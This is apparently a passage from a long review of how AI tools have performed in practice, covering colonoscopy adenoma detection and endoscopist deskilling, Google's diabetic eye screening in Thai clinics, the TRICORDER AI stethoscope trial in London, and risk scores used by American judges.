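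The largest study did find a rise in adenoma detection. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) analysed more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals and clinics. The health service installed AI at 42 randomly selected facilities, and another 97 served as controls. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, so AI added about 4.9 percentage points. Detection of other kinds of growth did not improve, and the researchers had no data on polyp size or advanced growths.

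Some of the negative results may be due to chance. The Stanford confidence interval runs from 17% lower odds of finding an adenoma to 56% higher odds. Stanford's data are therefore compatible with both the 22% increase in the veterans' study and the roughly 39% increase that the pooled trials imply. The trial in Europe and Canada analysed only 497 people, fewer than half the number needed to detect an eight-point rise reliably.

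The limited room for good endoscopists to improve doesn't explain the Stanford result, because the weakest third there did not clearly gain either. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, in GI & Hepatology News, reports that detection in the veterans' study rose at every level of starting skill, even among endoscopists who had been finding adenomas in more than 65% of patients. Of those who started below the 40% benchmark, 55% reached it with AI, compared with 20% at the control facilities.

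Stanford's endoscopists used the software in 97% of colonoscopies. They may have dismissed correct marks, but nobody recorded how often. In the veterans' study, half of the 124 endoscopists who answered a survey thought the software gave too many false alerts, but detection still rose.

Ladabaum and colleagues were most concerned that AI might give endoscopists a false sense of security and lead them to expose less of the bowel wall to the camera. This form of automation bias could cancel out the gain from the boxes. They also suggested that the earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit. Endoscopists in those trials knew what the researchers hoped to find and could see whether the AI was on, so they may have searched more carefully when it was. That would fit the smaller rise in the veterans' study, though its patients and starting rates also differed from those in the trials.

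### Do endoscopists lose skill?

Using AI might also make endoscopists worse at finding polyps without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies at four Polish centres from the three months before they installed AI with those done on days without AI in the three months after. The centres installed the software in late 2021 as part of a trial called ACCEPT, and after installation it switched on or off automatically depending on the date. All 19 endoscopists were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

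| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before installation | 795 | 28.4% |
| After installation, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After installation, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% was statistically significant before and after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy didn't change.

The patients may have changed as well as the endoscopists. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients with symptoms or previous polyps from their waiting lists. The study covered only these diagnostic colonoscopies, which rose in number from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the expected detection rate, but more of them were men, which raises it. The researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients had a colonoscopy,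 or how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that seasonal variation or a longer-term trend could explain the fall.

The last row of the table has two possible explanations. The endoscopists may have lost skill, with the software making up for about half of the loss, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would lower the rate with and without AI. A comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI could have helped to distinguish between these explanations, but the study had none.

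A commentary in the same journal, quoted by Healthcare in Europe (2025), called the result "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling". van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer the term "skill reallocation". They suggest that endoscopists who can rely on the boxes may get less practice at spotting polyps and pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this dangerous only if hospitals let endoscopists lose the skills they need when AI is absent or wrong. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues called their own study hypothesis-generating.

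In Norway, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. They measured the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
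| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among inexperienced endoscopists while they had AI was significant. Their apparent gain afterwards almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for who did each colonoscopy, because the three endoscopists with the lowest starting rates did few in the last phase. For the experienced group, the confidence interval runs from 24% lower to 12% higher odds of finding a polyp after AI, which excludes the 31% reduction estimated in Poland.

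This is evidence against a lasting loss of skill, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. The Norwegian endoscopists had stopped using AI altogether, while those in Poland still used it on other days. As Pedersen and colleagues point out, a temporary effect could have worn off. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 mm, and some of the adenomas missed in Poland may have been that small.

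Other studies are also fairly reassuring. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed endoscopists for three years at a hospital with AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline, though Pedersen and colleagues note that ordinary learning over such a long period could hide a loss. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* compared three endoscopists who trained with AI and three who trained without it. Those who had trained with AI later did better without it, but with only six people, differences in talent could easily explain the result.

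### When the comparison group gets worse

If using AI makes endoscopists worse at finding polyps without it, even a randomised trial can make AI look better than it is. Trials usually randomise patients, and the same endoscopists examine both groups. The group without AI would then receive worse care than patients did before AI was introduced, which would exaggerate the benefit of AI.

At the Polish centres, the detection rate was 28.4% before AI was installed. Afterwards, it was 22.4% without AI and 25.3% with it. A comparison of only the two later rates would suggest that AI had improved detection, but patients may have been worse off than before the centres had AI, even when it was on. Randomising patients can't reveal this because it doesn't preserve the endoscopists' earlier skill.

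Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the effect could explain part of the benefit in earlier trials. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the veterans' study compared facilities with AI to facilities without it, and detection still rose. However, that study didn't record which colonoscopies used AI, so it can't show whether endoscopists at the facilities with AI became worse at working without it.

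### Why guideline panels disagree

Three expert panels used the same review of 44 trials and came to different conclusions. A panel convened by the medical journal *The BMJ* suggested not using AI routinely. AGA's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy* makes no recommendation either way. The European society voted 13 to 6 to recommend AI for screening and for following up earlier polyps. Both the European society and the *BMJ* panel called their own recommendations weak.

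The disagreement is mainly about values. Both options put to the European panel described the benefits as uncertain, but only the option against AI called the burden of extra follow-up likely. Members who voted for AI gave more weight to possibly avoiding cancer, while those who voted against it gave more weight to avoiding unnecessary colonoscopies, anxiety and treatment. AGA saw the same "close tradeoff", according to Healio's *AGA stuck in neutral on AI-assisted colonoscopy guidance; ‘close tradeoff’ of cost/benefit* (2025), and decided the evidence was too uncertain to settle it. Patients could reasonably choose differently depending on whether they dread cancer or another colonoscopy more.

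Health services have to decide whether to use AI before the evidence is complete. The American veterans' health service chose to buy it for all its facilities based on the higher adenoma detection rate and the user survey. In England, NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026) allows hospitals to use six products for four years, provided the companies collect more evidence, including data on the size of the polyps found and cancers diagnosed after a colonoscopy.

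*Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* looks to ACCEPT, the trial that the Polish centres joined, for evidence on cancers and deaths. But ACCEPT alternates days with and without AI at the same centres. If using AI weakens endoscopists' unaided skill, patients examined on days without AI will get worse care than they would have had before the trial, and ACCEPT will overstate how many cancers AI prevents.

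## Screening devices in ordinary clinics in Thailand and London

Google's system for diabetic eye disease and an AI stethoscope from the American company Eko Health had both done well in accuracy tests. Unlike colonoscopy software, which hospital specialists use with a good camera they already have, these devices went to ordinary clinics, where nurses and family doctors had to fit them into a busy day. In Thailand, the eye system rejected many of the photographs that nurses took. In London, most of the practices that received the stethoscope were using it rarely or not at all a year later.

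### Google's eye system in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels in the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that senses light. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness, which early treatment can often prevent.

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retina specialists, half of them in Bangkok, according to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019). Most patients live 100 km or more from the provincial hospitals where eye doctors typically work. Nurses at local clinics photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist, whose answer can take up to ten weeks. Google's system could in principle give an answer in under ten minutes, while the patient is still at the clinic.

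In offline tests, systems of this kind had reached a sensitivity and a specificity above 90%. The same study tested Google's system on 25,326 photographs from the Thai screening programme, but the researchers used only gradable photographs, those clear enough to judge. The test therefore measured how well the system reads clear photographs, without measuring how often clinics can supply them.

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the system. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

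Rejecting a blurred photograph is reasonable, since a patient wrongly told they have no disease could lose their sight. But patients with rejected photographs had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses were especially frustrated when they saw no disease in the photograph and thought the trip unnecessary, though they may sometimes have been wrong about the disease, because they varied in how well they could judge the photographs. Some nurses lost time trying to retake or edit the image.

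An invented example shows how much the rejections matter. Suppose 1,000 people come for screening, 100 of them have the disease, and the system has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. If every photograph is gradable, it refers 90 of the people with the disease and 45 of the 900 without it. Now suppose it rejects a fifth of the photographs, from sick and healthy people alike, and the clinic refers those patients too. Referrals rise from 90 to 92 among people with the disease and from 45 to 216 among healthy people, 180 of whom have to travel because their photographs were rejected.

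The system also needed an internet connection because it uploaded each image to the cloud for analysis. Connections were slow at several clinics. Nurses said patients liked getting instant results and complained when they had to wait.

### Accuracy in the Thai screening programme

Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested the system on 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites in the national programme. It read each patient's photographs during the visit and recommended whether to refer them. Regional retina specialists then checked every image as a safety measure. The researchers compared both with the judgement of a separate panel of specialists:

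| Vision-threatening retinopathy | Google's system | Regional specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| PPV | 79.2% | 75.6% |

Out of 100 patients with vision-threatening disease, the system would miss about 9 and the specialists about 15. The system therefore remained highly accurate in Thai clinics. The researchers left out patients whose eyes the clinics could not photograph at all, but this can't have changed the figures much, because they excluded fewer than 4% of patients in total.

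The clinics referred 2,412 patients (31.5%), some for signs of disease and others because their photographs were ungradable or their eyesight was poor. The referral rate is therefore a better guide than the specificity to how many people had to make another trip.

Patients joined this study from December 2018 to March 2020, and the interviews with nurses took place alongside it, so these results don't mean that Google had solved the problems in the clinics. In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a commentary on the results, Yuan and Lee (2022) point out that slow connections and trouble with cameras and their operators still had no validated solutions. They also consider several expected benefits unproven, such as more patients following up a referral if they hear about it on the spot.

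The study also didn't test the system as a replacement for scarce specialists, since a specialist still looked at every image. Yuan and Lee add that the Thai programme's usual graders are not retina specialists, so having those graders check the system instead would be cheaper but might be less accurate. Patients who need treatment still have to find someone to provide it. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the system led to more people getting treatment or fewer losing their sight.

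### An AI stethoscope for family doctors

In heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly to meet the body's needs. In Britain, 70% to 80% of patients learn they have it only after an emergency hospital admission, although most had already seen a family doctor who had a chance to detect it. The early symptoms, such as breathlessness and tiredness, have many other causes.

Eko's stethoscope contains a microphone and two electrodes. The doctor holds it against the patient's chest for 15 seconds while it records the heart's sounds and electrical activity. An app on the doctor's phone sends the recording to the cloud, where three algorithms analyse it. One looks for a low ejection fraction, meaning that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out 40% or less of its blood with each beat. The others look for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that can lead to a stroke, and for heart valve disease.

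In *Point-of-care screening for heart failure with reduced ejection fraction using artificial intelligence*, Bachtiger, Petri and colleagues (2022) tested the first algorithm on 1,050 people having a heart scan in London. At the best position on the chest, 93.3% of recordings were clear enough to use. On those, the algorithm had an AUROC of 0.85, a sensitivity of 84.8% and a specificity of 69.5%. Fifteen people who had received the same training made all the recordings.

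About 10% of these patients had a low ejection fraction. At that prevalence, the stethoscope's sensitivity and specificity imply a positive predictive value of about 24%, so a doctor using it would follow up about three false alarms for each true case. That could still be acceptable for a quick test that leads to a blood test.

### One trial, two results

*Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) tested whether giving family doctors the stethoscope leads to more diagnoses. The trial randomly assigned 96 practices to have it and 109 to carry on as usual. Together, the practices had about 1.55 million registered patients. Clinicians used the stethoscope for 12,725 examinations.

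The researchers analysed the results in two ways. The first, an intention-to-treat analysis, covered all patients at both groups of practices. The second compared patients whom clinicians had examined with the stethoscope with similar patients at the practices without it. The figures are ratios of diagnosis rates, so 1 means no difference, and the brackets give the 95% confidence intervals:

| Condition | All patients | Examined patients |
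|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.94 (0.86–1.02) | 2.33 (1.28–4.26) |
| Atrial fibrillation | No significant increase | 3.45 (2.24–5.32) |
| Valve disease | No significant increase | 1.92 (1.09–3.40) |

The public heard about the second comparison first. Thomas Lumley, a biostatistician at the University of Auckland, writes in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026) that the researchers presented it at a conference in August 2025, after the trial had finished, and that the BBC and the *Guardian* reported a success. *The Lancet* published the intention-to-treat result five months later. Even then, Eko Health's *The Lancet Publishes TRICORDER Study* (2026) gave only the higher figures.

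The second comparison is weaker because clinicians chose which patients to examine with the stethoscope, even though practices were randomly assigned to receive it. They used it on people with symptoms such as breathlessness or swollen legs. Patients in the comparison group had seen a clinician in person at least once, but the clinician may not have listened to their hearts.

Suppose the stethoscope were useless. A doctor uses it on 1,000 patients she suspects of having heart problems, and 50 are diagnosed with heart failure, which she would have found anyway with a blood test and a scan. Another 1,000 patients of the same ages and with the same medical histories see their doctors for all sorts of reasons, and 20 get the diagnosis. The first group has 2.5 times as many diagnoses as the second, even though the stethoscope contributed to none of them.

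The researchers tried to prevent this by matching patients on the information in their records. But a doctor's suspicion often rests on things that are never recorded in a usable form, such as how breathless someone looked on walking in. A reader of StatsChat pointed out that the examined patients were also older and more often had high blood pressure and kidney disease. Matching can reduce such differences without removing them. The analysis also covered only about half the examined patients, because the researchers could not link the rest to their records.

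Atrial fibrillation had the highest ratio, and selection may also matter most there. Lumley notes that a doctor can detect the most important abnormal rhythm just by taking a pulse. A doctor who feels an irregular pulse has good reason to use a device that records the heart's electrical activity, so some of these patients may already have been on their way to a diagnosis.

The two results for heart failure are also hard to reconcile. Suppose 1% of the examined patients, about 127 people, would have been diagnosed that year without the stethoscope. If the stethoscope multiplied that number by 2.33, it added about 169 diagnoses. Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* reports that the 96 practices recorded 1,342 diagnoses in total. The ratio of 0.94 implies that they would have recorded about 1,430 without the device. An extra 169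 would have raised that total by 12%, but the upper end of the confidence interval is a rise of only 2%.

The 1% is an assumption, but probably not a high one for people with symptoms, since about 0.2% of all registered patients got the diagnosis. The stethoscope may well have helped some of the patients examined with it. A ratio near 1.28, the lower end of the confidence interval for examined patients, would fit the trial's main result much better than 2.33.

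### How the practices used it

Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026) reports that after 12 months, 70% of the practices had stopped using the stethoscope or used it infrequently. Pillay's *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!* adds that nearly 40% had stopped altogether. Five practices made 34% of all the recordings, and one of them made nearly a fifth.

The 972 clinicians who used the device averaged about 13 examinations each over the year, roughly one a month. With so little practice, many of them probably never got used to it.

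Total use was above the minimum the trial had planned for. In the protocol, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2025) expected at least 60 examinations per practice per year, and the actual average was about 133. They also planned to consider intervening if use fell below an average of five recordings per practice per month, and the average over the year was about 11. But one very busy practice can keep the average up when dozens of others have stopped using the device, so the number of practices still using it would have been a better warning sign.

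Clinicians mostly blamed the extra work. The stethoscope was not connected to the electronic patient record, so they had to enter its results by hand, and they sometimes struggled to get a clear signal. According to Pillay, they ranked a connection to the record above financial incentives as a way to increase use. They also had to run the app on their own phones and pair these with the stethoscope. A recording took 15 seconds, but the rest of the process could take up much more of a short appointment.

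The researchers had excluded practices with poor Wi-Fi or mobile reception in their consulting rooms, so those in the trial, unlike the Thai clinics, should have had few problems with slow connections. This probably made the trial a slightly easier test than a national roll-out would be.

False alarms added to the work. Two-thirds of the people whom the stethoscope flagged for suspected heart failure turned out not to have it after a blood test or heart scan. The earlier accuracy test had implied a higher share, three-quarters. The researchers advise using the stethoscope only on patients with symptoms, since routine checks on healthy people would produce a higher share of false alarms.

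Correctly flagged patients also faced a slow diagnostic process. Kelshiker and colleagues note in the protocol that only 10% of patients with suspected heart failure complete the recommended tests and specialist review on time. As with chest X-rays in LungIMPACT, speeding up the first step may help little if patients then wait for a scan.

### Did the device fail, or did adoption?

The trial's researchers think the stethoscope works but that low use limited its effect. Patrik Bächtiger, one of the lead researchers, says in Digital Health that such tools help "only if they are used and properly integrated into everyday clinical practice".

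The device's low use gives this view some support. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a 22% rise in heart failure diagnoses across all patients, but clinicians examined fewer than 2% of patients with the device. To produce a rise that large, about one examination in 40 would have had to reveal a case that doctors would otherwise have missed that year, a rate that hardly any screening tool could achieve.

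Better evidence comes from a randomised trial of a related algorithm in the United States. The Mayo Clinic first developed the stethoscope's ejection fraction algorithm for standard electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the chest and limbs. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* describes a trial of this original version with 120 primary care teams and 22,641 patients. Doctors diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 2.1% of patients with the algorithm and 1.6% without it. Pillay explains that nearly everyone used the software because it analysed ECGs automatically and sent an alert through the patient record. He attributes the difference between the two trials to integration rather than to one technology being better.

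That conclusion goes too far, because the technology differed as well. Bachtiger and colleagues cite a specificity of 85.7% for the original algorithm in an earlier test, compared with 69.5% for the stethoscope version at its best single position. The tests covered different patients and used slightly different definitions of a low ejection fraction, but the figures suggest that a standard ECG produces about half as many false alarms among people without the condition. The American trial shows that this kind of algorithm can increase diagnoses when it adds almost no work, but not that the stethoscope would do the same if Eko connected it to patient records.

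The AI stethoscope did better in Nigeria. Adedinsewo, Morales-Lara and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial of AI screening for weakened heart muscle in pregnant women and new mothers, published as *Artificial intelligence guided screening for cardiomyopathies in an obstetric population*. *Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection*, a review, reports that an AI stethoscope doubled detection compared with routine care. Heart scans are scarce in such settings, so a cheap test adds more than it does in London, where a family doctor can order a blood test for heart failure.

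Hinze's *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* describes another study, of 357 older patients, in which the AI stethoscope detected 92.3% of audible cases of moderate or severe valve disease and an ordinary stethoscope detected 46.2%. There were only 13 such cases, of which the AI stethoscope detected 12 and the ordinary one 6. Trained study coordinators used the AI device, and several authors were current or former employees of its maker. The study adds to the evidence that the device can work when practised people use it, but its performance with practised users was not the main problem in London.

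The stethoscope's accuracy in the London practices is less clear. The StatsChat reader, Florian Klinglmueller, found a sensitivity of only 20% to 40% in the trial's secondary analyses, with a specificity above 90%. If these figures count every kind of heart failure, part of the shortfall arises because only about half of patients with heart failure have a low ejection fraction. An algorithm that catches 85% of those would catch about 42% of the total. Even so, most patients with heart failure would get a negative result from the device, and a doctor who relied on that result could delay their diagnosis.

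The opposite view is that a device people stop using does not work in the sense that matters to a health service. The intention-to-treat result supports this view, since it reflects how much the practices used the stethoscope. The practices in the trial had volunteered and got the devices free, with a training session and a clinical guideline agreed by the regional health service. A practice that received the stethoscope in an ordinary roll-out would probably use it no more than these practices did.

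Doctors may also stop using a device partly because they have decided it isn't worth the effort. Their stated reasons were mostly about workflow, but most of the heart failure flags were false. If the device had regularly found serious disease that they had missed, more of them might have put up with typing in the results.

But that verdict applies only to the version tested. The intention-to-treat result can't rule out that a stethoscope connected to the patient record would find more heart failure, just as poor photographs in Thai clinics don't show that Google's system reads clear ones badly. For a health service deciding whether to buy the existing device, the second view is the right one. The first is a plausible prediction about a better-integrated device, but TRICORDER did not test it. Kelshiker and colleagues had listed integration with patient records, repeat training and newer hardware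 among the changes they could make if use was too low.

Eko Health says the findings have led to wider use of its stethoscopes in South London, Sussex and Wales. Unless those practices get a version that takes less work to use, the best available estimate is that they will diagnose about as much heart failure as they would without the stethoscopes.

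## Risk scores for judges

The London doctors had to record a patient with the stethoscope to get a result, but a judge gets a risk score without doing anything. Court staff calculate it from the defendant's record and put it in the file. The judge then decides whether to follow it.

American courts use these scores mainly at two points. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until the case is over, and whether to demand cash bail first. A pretrial score estimates the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again if released. After a conviction, a sentencing score estimates the risk of another offence.

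Most of the scores are simple statistical formulas. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of jurisdictions use before trial, adds up points for the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history. It rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new offence, each from 1 to 6, and flags some defendants as a risk for violence. A local formula turns these ratings into a recommendation, such as release without bail. Simple formulas lose little accuracy compared with complex models. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) cites research in which a rule using only age and past missed court dates did nearly as well as machine learning with 64 variables.

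### What a simulation promised in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) simulated letting a machine learning algorithm choose which defendants to release in New York City. In the simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the number of people in jail fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" here means failing to appear in court, the one risk that New York law required judges to weigh.

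Such a simulation must handle the selective labels problem. Researchers can observe missed court dates only among defendants whom a judge released. If the algorithm would release someone the judge jailed, nobody knows whether he would have missed court.

Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this problem by using the differences between judges. Cases reach judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of the 90 miss court. Strict judges release 80, of whom 15 miss court. The researchers can take the 90 whom the lenient judges released and have the algorithm select the ten it rates riskiest for jail. The other 80 all went free, so the researchers know how many missed court and don't have to guess. If only 11 did, the algorithm has done better than the strict judges at the same release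 rate.

This works only for an algorithm that jails more people than the lenient judges do. The main projections also had the algorithm release some defendants whom judges had jailed, and the researchers estimated their outcomes from those of released defendants with similar records. These estimates are too optimistic if judges jailed people for good reasons that the records don't show, such as a defendant's behavior in court. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore checked how far the gains would shrink if the jailed defendants were riskier than released defendants with similar records, and still found gains.

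This tests prediction much more carefully than most offline evaluations of medical AI do. But the simulation gave the algorithm the final decision, which in court belongs to the judge.

### Kentucky and Virginia

Kentucky made a risk score a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson studied more than a million criminal cases from before and after the change. Judges set noticeably easier bail terms at first, but the share of defendants released rose only a little. Easier terms don't change whether someone is released if they would have paid the bail anyway. The changes then faded as judges went back to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose somewhat, whereas the New York simulation had projected that more defendants could be released without such increases.

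The recommendations influenced some decisions. Albright (2024) compared Kentucky cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation, and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 50% in marginal cases. This is consistent with a small overall effect, because in many cases the judge would have made the same decision without a recommendation.

Virginia introduced a statewide sentencing score in July 2002 for people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud. The legislature wanted to free prison beds for violent offenders, so the score identified the quarter of eligible offenders least likely to commit another felony. For these offenders, a ticked box on the judge's worksheet recommended a shorter term or an alternative to jail or prison.

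Stevenson and Doleac first checked whether judges paid attention to the recommendation. They compared offenders just below the cut-off, who got the recommendation, with almost identical offenders just above it, who did not. Those who got it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Still, fewer than half of all offenders with the recommendation were spared the usual sentence.

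To find the score's overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared the change in sentences among eligible offenders with the change among people whose offences the score did not cover. Judges had jailed fewer people with low scores and more with high ones, and the net effect on incarceration was close to zero. If the score had improved judges' predictions, this shift should have reduced reoffending, but the researchers found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also seemed to use the score less over time.

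### Two randomised trials

Before-and-after comparisons can pick up the effects of other changes in the law or in policing. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* by running what they describe as the first randomised trial of a risk score in real court decisions. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. The judge received the PSA and its recommendation for even-numbered cases and decided without them for odd-numbered ones. The published results cover the first year of cases.

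In June 2026, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, published data from a larger trial in four Utah counties. There too, chance decided whether the judge saw the PSA:

| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,891 | 9,855 |
| Released without cash bail, judge alone | 75% | 18% |
| Released without cash bail, judge with score | 74% | 24% |
| Decision matched the recommendation, judge alone | 70% | 42% |
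| Decision matched the recommendation, judge with score | 76% | 48% |

When judges saw the score, their decisions matched its recommendations about 6 percentage points more often in both Dane County and Utah, but the release rate rose only in Utah. The Dane County judge was already more lenient than the PSA recommended. With the score, cash bail became more common where the PSA recommended it (from 43% to 52% of those cases) and less common where it did not (from 15% to 11%), and the two changes cancelled out. Utah's judges were much harsher than the PSA recommended, so following it more often mostly meant releasing people. Even with the score, they required cash bail in about seven in ten of the cases where the PSA recommended release.

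So a court can't predict the effect on its jail from the score's accuracy alone. It also has to know how far its judges' habits differ from the recommendations, and in which direction. Judges also vary in how strongly they respond to the recommendations, so a trial's measured effect depends on which judges took part. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) simulates this variation using the Dane County data.

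Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, asked whether the score made the Dane County decisions more accurate. They counted two kinds of error: releasing someone who then misses court or offends, and demanding bail from someone who would have done neither. Selective labels hide the second kind, but randomisation means that, on average, both groups contain the same share of people who would turn up if released. If one group has fewer of these people among those released, it must have more of them among those who had to post bail.

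In the published counts, the judge alone released 516 people per 1,000 cases who turned up for court and 231 who didn't. With the score, the figures were 511 and 233. That is about six more unnecessary bail demands, after rounding, and two more mistaken releases, or eight more errors in total. By a rough calculation, chance alone could move that total by about 70 in either direction. The trial found no improvement, but it was too small to rule out a moderate one.

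Utah's results are harder to judge, because whether more releases are good depends on their consequences. About 16% of defendants were rearrested within two years when the judge decided alone and 17% when the judge had the score, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Imai and colleagues calculate which set of decisions is better under different values. The more harm one thinks cash bail does to a defendant, the better the decisions made with the score look. For many combinations of values, the data aren't enough to tell which set is better.

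### What judges weigh that the score leaves out

Judges in Virginia departed from the score most clearly for young offenders. Age is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so young offenders get high scores. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider a 19-year-old less to blame than a 40-year-old for the same crime.

Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. The chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points for young offenders relative to older ones, compared with an actual relative rise of 4 points. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) add that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young offenders. Judges gave up much of that reduction because they did not want to give young offenders longer sentences.

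This also casts doubt on the simulations, because a judge who knowingly spares a risky young man looks the same in the data as one who failed to see the risk. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier research overestimated how many prediction errors judges make. Kleinberg and colleagues had considered that judges might care about other things, such as violence or racial inequality, but leniency towards the young is a separate aim, and it conflicts directly with the score's use of age as one of its main inputs.

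Judges also have reputations to protect. If someone they release commits a serious crime, the public hears about it, but few people notice when someone who would have done no harm is kept in jail. A low score gives the judge some protection from blame. Albright thinks this explains the effect of lenient recommendations in Kentucky, and it may also explain a result from Virginia. The state's separate score for sex offenders could only raise the recommended maximum sentence, yet sentences for rape fell after the state introduced it. Judges may have felt safer being lenient when an offender's score supported it.

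The same score can also lead to different decisions for different people, which an audit of the formula alone would miss. In Kentucky, Albright found that recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with equal scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no change in racial disparities across Virginia, but disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the score, partly because judges there were more lenient to white offenders with high scores than to Black offenders with the same scores. In the early Dane County data, the PSA seemed to make decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores.

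Judges are only part of the explanation. Even a score that Stevenson and Doleac built themselves under ideal conditions accounted for less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. It could still sort many offenders by risk, but perhaps not much better than a judge who had read the same criminal record.

Risk scores also don't measure how a judge's decision would change the risk. Suppose two defendants each have a 30% chance of rearrest if released. They would get the same score even if cash bail would cut the risk to 5% for one and leave it unchanged for the other. Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores" that account for what would happen under each decision, though they have not built one for courts to use.

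### Telling good overrides from bad ones

Judges often override risk-score recommendations. *Judging Risk* reports a federal judge's finding that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from release recommendations as much as 66% of the time. Such departures are not necessarily failures, because judges know things that a nine-item formula leaves out. In Dane County, for example, the judge had a police officer's account of the arrest and sometimes heard about the defendant's job and family.

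Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the PSA automatically would have produced more errors than the judge made, whether or not the judge saw the score. A large language model also did worse than the judge. But the comparison favours leniency, so it doesn't establish that the judge's overrides were good. Suppose 70 of every 100 defendants would turn up if released. Demanding bail from 25 people picked at random produces 40 errors on average, and demanding it from 36 produces about 44. The PSA recommended bail for about 36% of defendants and the judge demanded it from about 25%, so the judge could have made fewer errors without being any better at predicting who would turn up.

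A fairer test compares judges' decisions with decisions based on the score alone, at the same release rate. Suppose both methods release 80 of 100 similar defendants. If 10 of the 80 released by the judge miss court, compared with 14 of the 80 released by score, the judge has useful information that the score misses. Researchers can check a judge's decision to override the score and release someone by seeing what that defendant does, but to check overrides that send someone to jail, they again need the decisions of more lenient judges, as in the New York simulation.

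The Utah data hint that judges can pick out safer defendants. Among defendants whom the PSA did not recommend releasing, and whose judges did not see the PSA, 17% of those released without bail were rearrested, compared with 23% of those who had to post bail. But the judges may have relied on details of the criminal record that a yes-or-no recommendation leaves out, and bail itself may have changed what people did afterwards. Imai and colleagues warn against treating such raw differences as a measure of good decisions.

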